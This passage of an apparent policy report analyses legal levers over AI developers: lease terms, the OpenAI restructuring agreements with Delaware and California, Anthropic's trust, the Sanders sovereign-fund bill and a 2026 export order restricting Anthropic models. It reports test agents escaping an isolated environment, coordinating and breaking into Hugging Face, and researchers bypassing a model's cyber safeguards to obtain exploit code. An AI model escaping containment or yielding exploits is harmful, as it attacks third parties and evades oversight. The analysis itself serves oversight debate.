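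The government is still negotiating a lease for a one-gigawatt data centre at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum for the negotiations. The agency said this was not a final award (NNSA, 2026), so officials could still ask for a lease term on model evaluation.

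Such a term would have to bind whichever company trains the models. Brookfield will run the Paducah campus, but other companies may train models there. A promise by Brookfield to cooperate with evaluations would be of little use if those companies had not agreed to hand over their models. The lease would need to require Brookfield to put the same condition in every contract with an AI developer and to exclude any developer that refused.

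### What a statute can and cannot preserve

Biden's evaluation term disappeared before any company had to comply with it. March-in rights, however, have survived every change of president since 1980, and a commerce secretary cannot repeal them without Congress.

The CHIPS Act's clawback on research partnerships is mandatory, but Bayh-Dole lets an agency decline to march in even when one of the four grounds applies. NIH could therefore leave its march-in rights unused for decades without breaking the law.

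## OpenAI's restructuring and the two attorneys general

Delaware and California used existing charity law to obtain conditions on how OpenAI makes safety decisions, without buying shares or paying a subsidy. Charity law lets an attorney general go to court if a nonprofit's assets stop serving its stated purpose. Like march-in rights, this power leaves a lot to an official's discretion. In October 2025, attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California chose to let OpenAI restructure in return for twenty commitments, one of which preserves a committee's power to halt the release of a model.

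### Why OpenAI needed the states' agreement

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit company, under the nonprofit's control, to raise money. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. Investors wanted a more conventional company, but control of the business was a valuable charitable asset, so the nonprofit could not give it away.

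Delaware's attorney general had authority because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated there, and California's had authority because the nonprofit operates and holds assets there. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites a state law that makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts, including out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California.

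Under OpenAI's first plan, the nonprofit would have lost control of the business, and both states began asking questions early. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) covered Jennings's inquiry in October 2024, and The Markup (2025) reported that California had asked about asset transfers and the value of OpenAI's assets. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions", but it had already agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

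OpenAI had good reason to negotiate, because a lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring for years while investors waited. Neither state had to prove that the restructuring was unlawful. Fortune (2025) called Delaware's agreement a "critical regulatory hurdle". Nippon Steel was in a similar position when it accepted the US government's terms for U.S. Steel. Attorneys general could rarely use this leverage with other AI developers, because few of them began as charities.

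### Who holds the rights, and over what

The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds its Class N shares, which work like a private golden share. As long as the foundation holds them, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval before it may:

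- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- change its mission;
- merge, or sell material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for some acquisitions;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

These terms protect thoroughly against a change of control, because someone who bought most of the company's ordinary shares still could not choose its directors. But the foundation's own board may decide to give up the Class N shares, just as British ministers could redeem theirs.

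A different body, the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board, has authority over releases. Under the memorandum, it can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This avoids a problem with the charter of the fictional developer Larkfield, which did not cover a model that scored just under the threshold. Jennings's terms include the same power to stop a release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

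The foundation and the company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions related to safety and security. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", so its authority probably extends to internal deployment, though this is hard to confirm because the contract is not public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, notes that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security decision.

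### What the states learn in advance

The foundation must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice that omits material facts does not start the 21-day period. The attorney general can hire experts to review the plan at the foundation's expense. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms that Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

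The memorandum requires no such notice of a release. Senior company staff meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the foundation's board are available to meet it twice a year. OpenAI promised to provide timely information about its operations for these meetings, but it could test and release a model between two quarterly meetings.

The committee is better informed than the states. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the same safety information as the board. However, this access would not help him learn of a problem that managers kept from the board.

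### Who decides, and by what standard

The company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The same rule applies to the committee's members. This standard is much clearer than anything in U.S. Steel's charter.

The mission is still broad enough to support opposite decisions. One director might think humanity benefits from getting a powerful model quickly, and another might think the same model is too dangerous. The foundation also owns a stake in the company worth nearly $200 billion, which pays for its charitable work. Its directors must ignore that money when they make decisions about safety, but an outsider would find it hard to prove that they had considered it.

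The two boards are also nearly identical. In September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards in July, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The states required a second foundation-only director by late October 2026, but OpenAI had not named one when Not For Private Gain published its review in September. Even with a second, most of the directors overseeing the company for the foundation would also sit on the company's board.

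The committee has nevertheless used its power. In May 2026 Kolter testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders. He said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He also said that nobody had pushed back. Without dates and model names, it is impossible to tell whether either formal request came after the restructuring or how serious the risks were.

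OpenAI's best-known delay seems to have come from its staff. In September 2026 the company held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The article does not mention the committee. Managers may have expected the committee to object, but they also had their own reasons to wait, since OpenAI had just disclosed that its AI agents had accessed government websites without authorization.

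### What an attorney general could do about a dangerous release

Neither attorney general can veto a release. If the committee approves a dangerous model, Bonta can ask questions and urge it to reconsider, but the memorandum does not let him overrule it. He could sue, arguing that the directors had weighed profits or otherwise betrayed the charity's mission. He would need evidence of how they decided, and a judge might well hesitate to overrule the committee on a technical risk.

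Bonta's case would be much stronger if the company released a model after the committee had refused, or without asking it. OpenAI promised that the committee would keep its power to halt releases. Under the memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, so Bonta could ask that court to make OpenAI follow the committee's decision. But the foundation signed the memorandum, while the company releases the models. The court might therefore order the foundation to act, by enforcing its own contract with the company or replacing the company's directors. That would take longer than an order against the company, and the delay would matter a great deal if the company was about to publish the model's weights.

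He could also sue if OpenAI tried to weaken the committee. The foundation must give him advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, so he might be able to act before the change took effect.

The memorandum sets no fine for a breach. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate, so he could perhaps reopen the matter if the company had seriously misled him. But undoing the restructuring after investors had bought into it would be a drastic penalty for most breaches.

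An attorney general can also use laws that are not specific to charities, such as those against unfair business practices. These laws apply to any developer that does business in the state, and Bonta used them in November 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The arrangement's hardest challenge so far arose during testing rather than a release. In July 2026 AI agents running on experimental models that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 took part in the attack. On 27 June OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later.

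A veto over releases could not have prevented any of this, but the committee's wider authority over development might have, if its members had known what was happening. It is not publicly known whether anyone told them about the earlier escapes. The members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack.

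Bonta opened an investigation in September and soon issued a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware had also served a subpoena. Two weeks later Bonta sued both the foundation and the company. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

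In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. He says it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, neither the regular meetings under the memorandum nor the subpoenas gave California the information it needed. OpenAI disputes this, telling the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical reports and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

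The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not the charity law behind the memorandum. A state that never negotiated with OpenAI could bring a similar case under its own laws. Pennsylvania, for example, had no part in the restructuring but, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, joined a 15-state coalition demanding answers about the attack. California's special terms with OpenAI have so far been less useful against unsafe testing than a law that covers every business in the state.

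The terms appear unchanged. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and in September Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to the company's charter. According to the Economic Security Project, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's and the committee's rights will remain in force after the listing, and that the 5% public stake OpenAI has offered would not come out of the foundation's shares.

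### Is the foundation really in control?

Supporters of the agreement thought it balanced safety against OpenAI's need to compete. Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, said it kept a nonprofit "focusing on Americans' best interests" in charge (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Bonta said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). A year later he accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety.

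Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about the two formal delays is some evidence against this. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Given that view, he may not be quick to use the foundation's powers.

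Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) took a middle position, calling the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first plan but still contrary to the charity's mission. This seems fair. In 2023, the nonprofit had the formal power to dismiss Sam Altman but couldn't make the dismissal last. If the committee halted a valuable model today, a state could support it in court. But the committee would have to act first, and two short delays don't show that it would block a release worth billions of dollars.

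### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has a similar special share with no state agreement behind it. Its independent Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint most of the company's directors through its own class of stock. Anthropic designed the trust so that its trustees would have no financial stake in the company, which makes them more independent than OpenAI's foundation directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board. But the trustees' shares give them influence over who runs Anthropic without giving them a right to halt a particular model. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen or replace them, which could easily take longer than the release. The trust's powers may also be less secure. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change those powers without the trustees' consent.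 Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general could use charity law to demand notice of such a change or go to court to prevent it.

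## Proposals for public shares in AI companies

The special shares at OpenAI and Anthropic belong to private bodies. In the summer of 2026, American politicians and OpenAI discussed giving shares in AI companies to the public. OpenAI proposed a 5% public stake in its own company, while a Senate bill would require a 50% public stake in every large AI company in the country.

### Who proposed what

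President Trump said publicly on 5 June 2026 that the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had approached the White House about a government stake more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026).

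On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would put half of each AI company's shares into a public fund. Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the U.S. government a 5% stake. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) explains that OpenAI would donate the shares to a public wealth fund and wanted other AI companies to do the same.

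None of these proposals had taken effect by early December 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* described Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse if it does not pass before that Congress ends on 3 January 2027. OpenAI's talks with the government were "very preliminary" in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and no agreement appears to have followed. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining, and eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reported that Microsoft was not very interested.

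Trump does not appear to have taken a stake in any of the companies he named, but his administration has kept investing in other companies. By November the government held stakes in 40 companies, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026).

The government would probably need new legislation to take a stake in an AI developer. It acquired its Intel shares with money from the CHIPS Act, and no similar law covers AI developers. In the July podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby discussed a House bill that would give the government's investments a general legal framework. Patterson also mentioned a lawsuit challenging the Intel deal on the grounds that Congress must authorise the government to become part-owner of a listed company.

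### A tax that companies pay in shares

The Sanders bill calls the transfer a tax. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional AI developer, has 100 shares. The bill accepts only newly issued shares, so Larkfield could not pay by handing over 50 of its existing ones. By the calculation in American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, it would have to issue 100 more, so that the fund owned 100 out of 200. An investor who owned 10% of the company would then own 5%.

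Larkfield would do this for each class of shares separately, whatever its charter said about issuing new ones. Holding a class with extra votes would not protect founders, since the fund would receive as many of those shares as they had. If Larkfield later issued shares to new investors or staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number.

Buybacks would upset this balance. If Larkfield bought a single voting share from a private investor and cancelled it, the fund would own 100 out of 199, a majority. The bill has no rule for returning to an even split. A company that underpaid the tax could also lose its half, because the penalty is calculated as if the fund's share were 60%.

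#### Which companies would pay

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. These include data centre operators, chipmakers, manufacturers of advanced robots, and developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust every year. Companies that also have other businesses, as Google does, would have to separate their AI business within 90 days.

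The revenue threshold makes sense for a fund meant to distribute wealth, but it is a poor way to identify dangerous models. A developer with a very capable model and few customers would owe nothing. If Larkfield kept its best model for internal use and relied on investors' money, its revenue could stay under $200 million indefinitely.

#### Who would vote the shares

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would appoint its members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and three from lists provided by the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. One seat would go to a representative of public safety or national security, and another to someone with experience of AI.

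Commissioners would serve five-year terms. They could not own any part of an AI company that the tax covered, or work for one in the five years after leaving. These rules are much stricter than any that apply to the golden share in U.S. Steel, where one person makes the decisions.

The commission would have to promote five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank them, so if delaying a dangerous model might bankrupt Larkfield, commissioners could cite the text to justify either delaying the model or releasing it.

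### What half the votes can block

With 100 of Larkfield's 200 votes, the fund could defeat any motion that needed a majority, because the other shareholders would have only 100 votes between them. It would need one more vote to pass such a motion itself.

Delaware law makes the fund somewhat stronger than this in practice. A merger or a change to the charter needs a majority of all outstanding votes, but most other motions need only a majority of the votes represented at the meeting. Some investors in a listed company nearly always stay away. If the owner of just one share stayed away, the fund would have 100 votes out of 199 and could pass an ordinary motion alone.

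| Decision | Who normally decides | Fund with 50% of the votes | Shareholder with 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger or charter change | The board, then a majority of all votes | Can block it | Cannot block it alone |
| Choice of directors | Shareholders, with the most votes winning | Ties if everyone else backs the same rivals, and wins if anyone stays away | Cannot choose any alone |
| Release of a model | Managers | No vote | No vote |
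| Internal deployment | Managers | No vote | No vote |

The bill would therefore be a strong defence against a hostile change of control. The fund could vote down a merger, and someone who bought every privately owned share would still have only half the votes.

The fund would have much less influence over releases. Larkfield's managers do not ask shareholders before they launch a model, so the fund would have no motion to vote down. Sanders told reporters that public control of voting shares would give Americans "the ability to prevent AI developments which will negatively impact their lives", according to Roll Call. The shares would give them that ability only indirectly, through the choice of directors.

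### What board seats would add

The bill requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow, without giving a number. Sanders had described equal representation on each board in a New York Times article previewing the bill. Delaware's default rules don't guarantee that outcome, because the candidates with the most votes win. If all the other shareholders voted for the same rival candidates, the vote would tie and the existing directors would stay in office. If a few of those shareholders didn't vote, the fund could win every seat.

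Suppose Larkfield's board had ten members and the fund chose five. Those five could block anything that needed the board's approval, because a tied vote fails. But a motion to stop a release would also fail on a tie, and the managers could go ahead. To stop a release, the fund's directors would need a sixth vote, unless a rule required the board's approval for every major model release, in which case their five votes would be enough to veto it.

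Even without a majority, the directors would hear about plans and could ask for test results. The bill does not specify whether they could pass this information on to the commission. The government's director at U.S. Steel faces the same difficulty. The bill also does not require a company to notify anyone before a release.

Directors usually owe a duty of loyalty to the company, but the bill would require the fund's directors to advance the five public goals even at the company's expense, and would protect them from liability for doing so. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects that this protection would extend to other board members who went along with them. That is a real drawback for private shareholders, who could lose money without being able to sue. But without protection, the fund's directors would be of little use in an emergency, because they could be sued for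 putting safety first.

#### A conflict with existing safeguards

The bill could also weaken some developers' existing safeguards. Since the tax applies to every class of shares, OpenAI would apparently have to issue the fund as many of the controlling Class N shares as its foundation holds. The foundation could then no longer be sure of choosing the directors alone. The trust that appoints most of Anthropic's directors would have the same problem with its own class of shares.

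The bill would also free the fund's directors from the rule in OpenAI's charter that only the mission counts in safety decisions. A director could then support a risky release because it would protect jobs, or because OpenAI was falling behind a competitor. A better draft would exempt shares meant to protect a company's safety commitments, and put public safety ahead of the other goals.

### Would the bill allow an industry-wide pause?

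Sen. Bernie Sanders's proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would own half of every large developer, so it could in principle slow them all down together, which a golden share in one company could not do. When he introduced the bill, Sanders said Americans "must have the ability to slow it down" (Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

The text forbids the commission from using its rights in competing companies in any way that "coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating" how they compete. Launch timing is an ordinary part of competition, so if the commission used its votes to make OpenAI and Anthropic both hold back their next models for three months, it would be hard to argue that this had no coordinating effect.

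The commission might try to avoid the problem by judging each company separately on its own test results. If several models had the same dangerous ability, it could reach the same decision about each of them without any common plan. But the ban covers effects as well as intentions, so a company that wanted to release its model would have a good argument in court.

American Action Forum, by contrast, worries that the ban would not work. It points out that the fund's directors would all have the same goals, so they might vote alike across the industry without being instructed to. It also cites section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law that bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors. The commission could appoint different people to each board, but competition authorities have argued that the law also bars a single investor from having representatives on both boards.

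The ban has a good purpose, because an owner with half of every AI company could raise prices across the industry. Congress could keep it for prices, customers and wages, but add an exception for safety measures that have published reasons and a time limit.

### Could a president dismiss the commissioners?

Under the bill, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld the same wording for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), but its recent decisions have strongly favoured the president. In 2020 it struck down similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In September 2025 it let Trump keep a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission out of office while her case continued.

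The limit on dismissals would probably not survive, because voting half the shares in the country's AI industry to change how it behaves looks a lot like executive power. Supporters of the bill could argue that the commission would manage investments, not enforce the law, but that would be hard to argue about a body that Sanders wants to "block decisions that hurt the American people".

The fund itself might well survive. In the 2020 case the Court removed the protection against dismissal from the law and left the bureau in place. If it did the same here, the commission would keep its shares and board seats, but the president could dismiss its members for votes the president opposed. Supporting the bill therefore means accepting the risk that a president one distrusts will direct how the fund votes.

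The bill's transparency rules would help a little. The commission would have to publish its shareholder votes every quarter and report each year on what commissioners had done as company directors. But another clause bars commissioners from serving as directors. This is presumably a drafting error, and the reports should cover the directors the commission appoints.

### Why 5% blocks nothing

A shareholder with 5% of the votes can defeat a motion alone only if the motion needs more than 95% support. In ordinary votes, its 5% changes the result only when the other shareholders are almost evenly divided.

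A minority shareholder with a large enough stake can block decisions that require more than a simple majority. R Street, a free-market think tank, describes how France did this at the carmaker Renault in 2015. Renault's board proposed keeping one vote per share, although a new French law gave double votes to long-term shareholders such as the state. The government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake temporarily from 15% to almost 20%, and then voted the proposal down. French companies need a two-thirds majority to change their bylaws, so this stake was enough to block the proposal, but a 5% stake would have been far too small.

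At OpenAI, a 5% shareholder would have even less influence, because the foundation alone appoints the company's directors. The Next Web notes that nobody has settled what votes the donated shares would carry, or whether the foundation's rights would need renegotiating. The government might get no votes, or might have to vote in line with the board's recommendations, as it normally must at Intel.

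The government would have to negotiate a separate consent right to gain a say over releases. OpenAI could grant that right without giving away the stake, which is worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. The public can therefore infer almost nothing about the government's control from the size of the stake.

### The owner as regulator

A government that owned part of OpenAI would gain financially from model releases it might need to block. When news of the offer came out, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Axios observed that a stake would give the government "a vested interest" in such decisions.

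This interest grows with the government's stake. If delaying a model reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, a government with 5% of the company would lose about $4.3 billion on paper, which is small beside a federal budget of around $7 trillion. A government with half the company would lose about $43 billion. If AI companies in general lost 10% of their value, the fund that Sanders proposes would lose $700 billion of its estimated $7 trillion.

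The payments to the public could matter more to politicians than the paper losses. Sanders's office estimates that an annual payout of 5% would give everyone in America more than $1,000. Sanders said the payout, about $350 billion a year, would come from dividends. Because the fund would own only half the shares, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion in dividends in total. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not currently profitable. A commission that delayed several profitable models might have to explain to voters why their payments had shrunk.

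The government's stake in Intel provides some evidence that ownership changes how officials behave. After the government bought the stake, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips, according to Mallaby, citing The New York Times. The government already wanted Intel to succeed for security reasons, so the shares may not have been his main motive. But a regulator that also promotes a company's products will find it harder to order them off the market.

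Mallaby suspects that OpenAI wants this kind of support. He thinks a stake would signal to investors, before the company goes public, that the government was on its side and would help it win contracts. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the developers may be seeking insurance against regulation. OpenAI says a stake would let ordinary people share in the gains from AI. All these motives could be present, but sharing the gains would not require the government to own shares in a company whose releases it reviews.

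Ma (2026), in *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, argues that a well-designed public fund can avoid conflicts between regulation and ownership. A fund with no votes, run separately from the officials who assess models, would reduce these conflicts. But it would lack the control that Sanders wants, and elected politicians would still benefit from larger payments.

### Does public ownership bring public control?

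Sanders's main argument is that a few executives, whom voters cannot remove, now make choices that could affect everyone's work and safety. He told reporters that he wanted to go further than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by giving the public "the ability to stand up and say no". Ownership would give the public a place inside the company, whereas a regulator might not see a problem until too late.

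Wu asks which forms of ownership strengthen oversight, and the proposals differ widely in this respect. Donated shares without special rights could distribute some of OpenAI's gains but would not improve oversight. The board seats in the Sanders bill would give the public information and some influence. A consent right over releases would give the public the most direct control but no money. A government could combine these tools, but it should not expect one to substitute for another.

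Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, support Senator Bernie Sanders’ goals but think that public shares in AI companies would defeat them. They argue that a government that depends on AI profits will remove regulations, tolerate the exploitation of workers and encourage careless uses of AI. Their main example is Norway, where they say the government's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. They would instead tax AI companies, perhaps on the energy that data centres use, and have governments build public AI models to compete with private ones.

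Their warning about profits is persuasive, but it partly applies to a tax too, because a government that taxed data centres' energy would also collect more money as the industry grew. Owning shares probably creates a stronger temptation, since share prices react immediately to a decision about a single model. The two hope the Swiss model Apertus will push companies to behave better. Public models might do that, but they could not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

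Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, draw the opposite lesson from Norway, which is that a public owner can pursue aims other than profit. Norway's sovereign wealth fund votes its shares to limit executives' pay and promote the hiring of women, and the government has told it to press more than 7,000 companies to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. But a fund can wait years for such campaigns to change a company, so they don't show that it could stop a valuable product in the weeks before a launch.

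Wilkins and Tucker also overestimate what one seat can do. They suggest that a public voice on a board could cancel a harmful order from managers "on pain of dismissal", but one director cannot dismiss anyone without a majority of the board. They are more convincing on money. They expect the shares to bring in only tens of billions of dollars a year at current valuations, far less than the $350 billion needed for payments of $1,000. But this would make the government less dependent on AI profits than Sanders and Schneier fear.

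R Street argues that politicians would use the shares for political ends. At Airbus, France and Germany argued over whose workers should bear the cost of delays to the A380 airliner, and the company's chief executive called political interference "a poison". R Street thinks the problem would be worse in AI because models produce information, so a government that influenced a developer could shape what people read and believe. This fear is reasonable, given the Chinese state's role in choosing ByteDance's chief censor.

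R Street's claim that government ownership "reliably produces" stagnation is less convincing. Airbus became Boeing's main competitor with governments among its owners, as R Street acknowledges. R Street also cites Germany's slow broadband, but that may be due as much to Deutsche Telekom's position as a former monopoly as to the state's shares in it. R Street's argument about motives is stronger. The U.S. government used its rights at Granite City to save jobs, and a future administration could use a stake in an AI developer to protect jobs or punish a critic.

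Wilkins and Tucker accept much of this. They warn that a cautious government might never vote against managers, while the Trump administration might use its votes to enrich the president's family. They propose that Congress oversee how the government votes its shares, as it oversees regulation. Oversight could discourage misuse over time, but a congressional hearing would usually come after a model's release. They also argue that reformers cannot wait for a government they trust, because AI is developing too quickly. That speed is also a reason to decide now what a government may do with its shares, since later governments will inherit them.

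## The 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models

In June 2026, while politicians in Washington discussed public stakes in AI companies, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide. The government owned no shares in Anthropic and used export control law, which normally governs what American companies may send abroad.

### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

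Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that Amazon took its concerns to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had telephoned U.S. Steel about Granite City. The company had about 90 minutes to comply.

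Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national, inside the United States or abroad, could access either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

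Anthropic had a commercial reason to downplay the problem, but other experts could check its claim, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed a letter supporting its position. The public evidence favours Anthropic on this technique but does not settle whether Fable's safeguards were good enough overall.

On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

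According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's final letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. The arrangement resembles Lawson's bargain with BP over Britoil, but BP's undertakings were public and had an end date. The detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments are secret, and the letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls.

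### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. They take effect immediately, without public consultation.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. This regulation is a poor match for an order that also covered Canadians and Germans.

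A more basic problem is that Fable's users never received the model. They sent prompts to a computer that Anthropic controlled and got answers back. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

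The government could argue that giving a foreign laboratory access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because the laboratory might ask it an enormous number of questions and train a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this, because the regulations do not generally treat technology as released merely because someone could extract it with great effort. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks the rules clearly suit model weights and arguably cover some dangerous outputs, but he too finds it far from clear that remote use of a model is an export.

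Anthropic publicly objected to the order but obeyed it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, and no court appears to have decided whether they were lawful. As with Portugal's veto over the sale of Vivo, the government obtained a delay before a court could review its power to impose one.

### Fast, but after the release

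Lutnick could have sent a similar letter to any American developer, including one that had never taken public money. He needed no charter, shareholder vote or negotiation. Disobedience could also bring criminal penalties, a more serious threat than a clawback or a lawsuit for breach of contract.

The order's scope was odd because it restricted foreigners but left Americans free to use both models. If Anthropic had been able to check citizenship, it could have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to attack a hospital's computers. A developer that builds a nationality check could therefore avoid a worldwide shutdown under a similar order. A consent right could instead cover a model's release to any user, regardless of nationality.

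The order also affected internal deployment, but only by excluding Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that such a rule might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The company's American staff could lawfully have kept using Mythos for any purpose.

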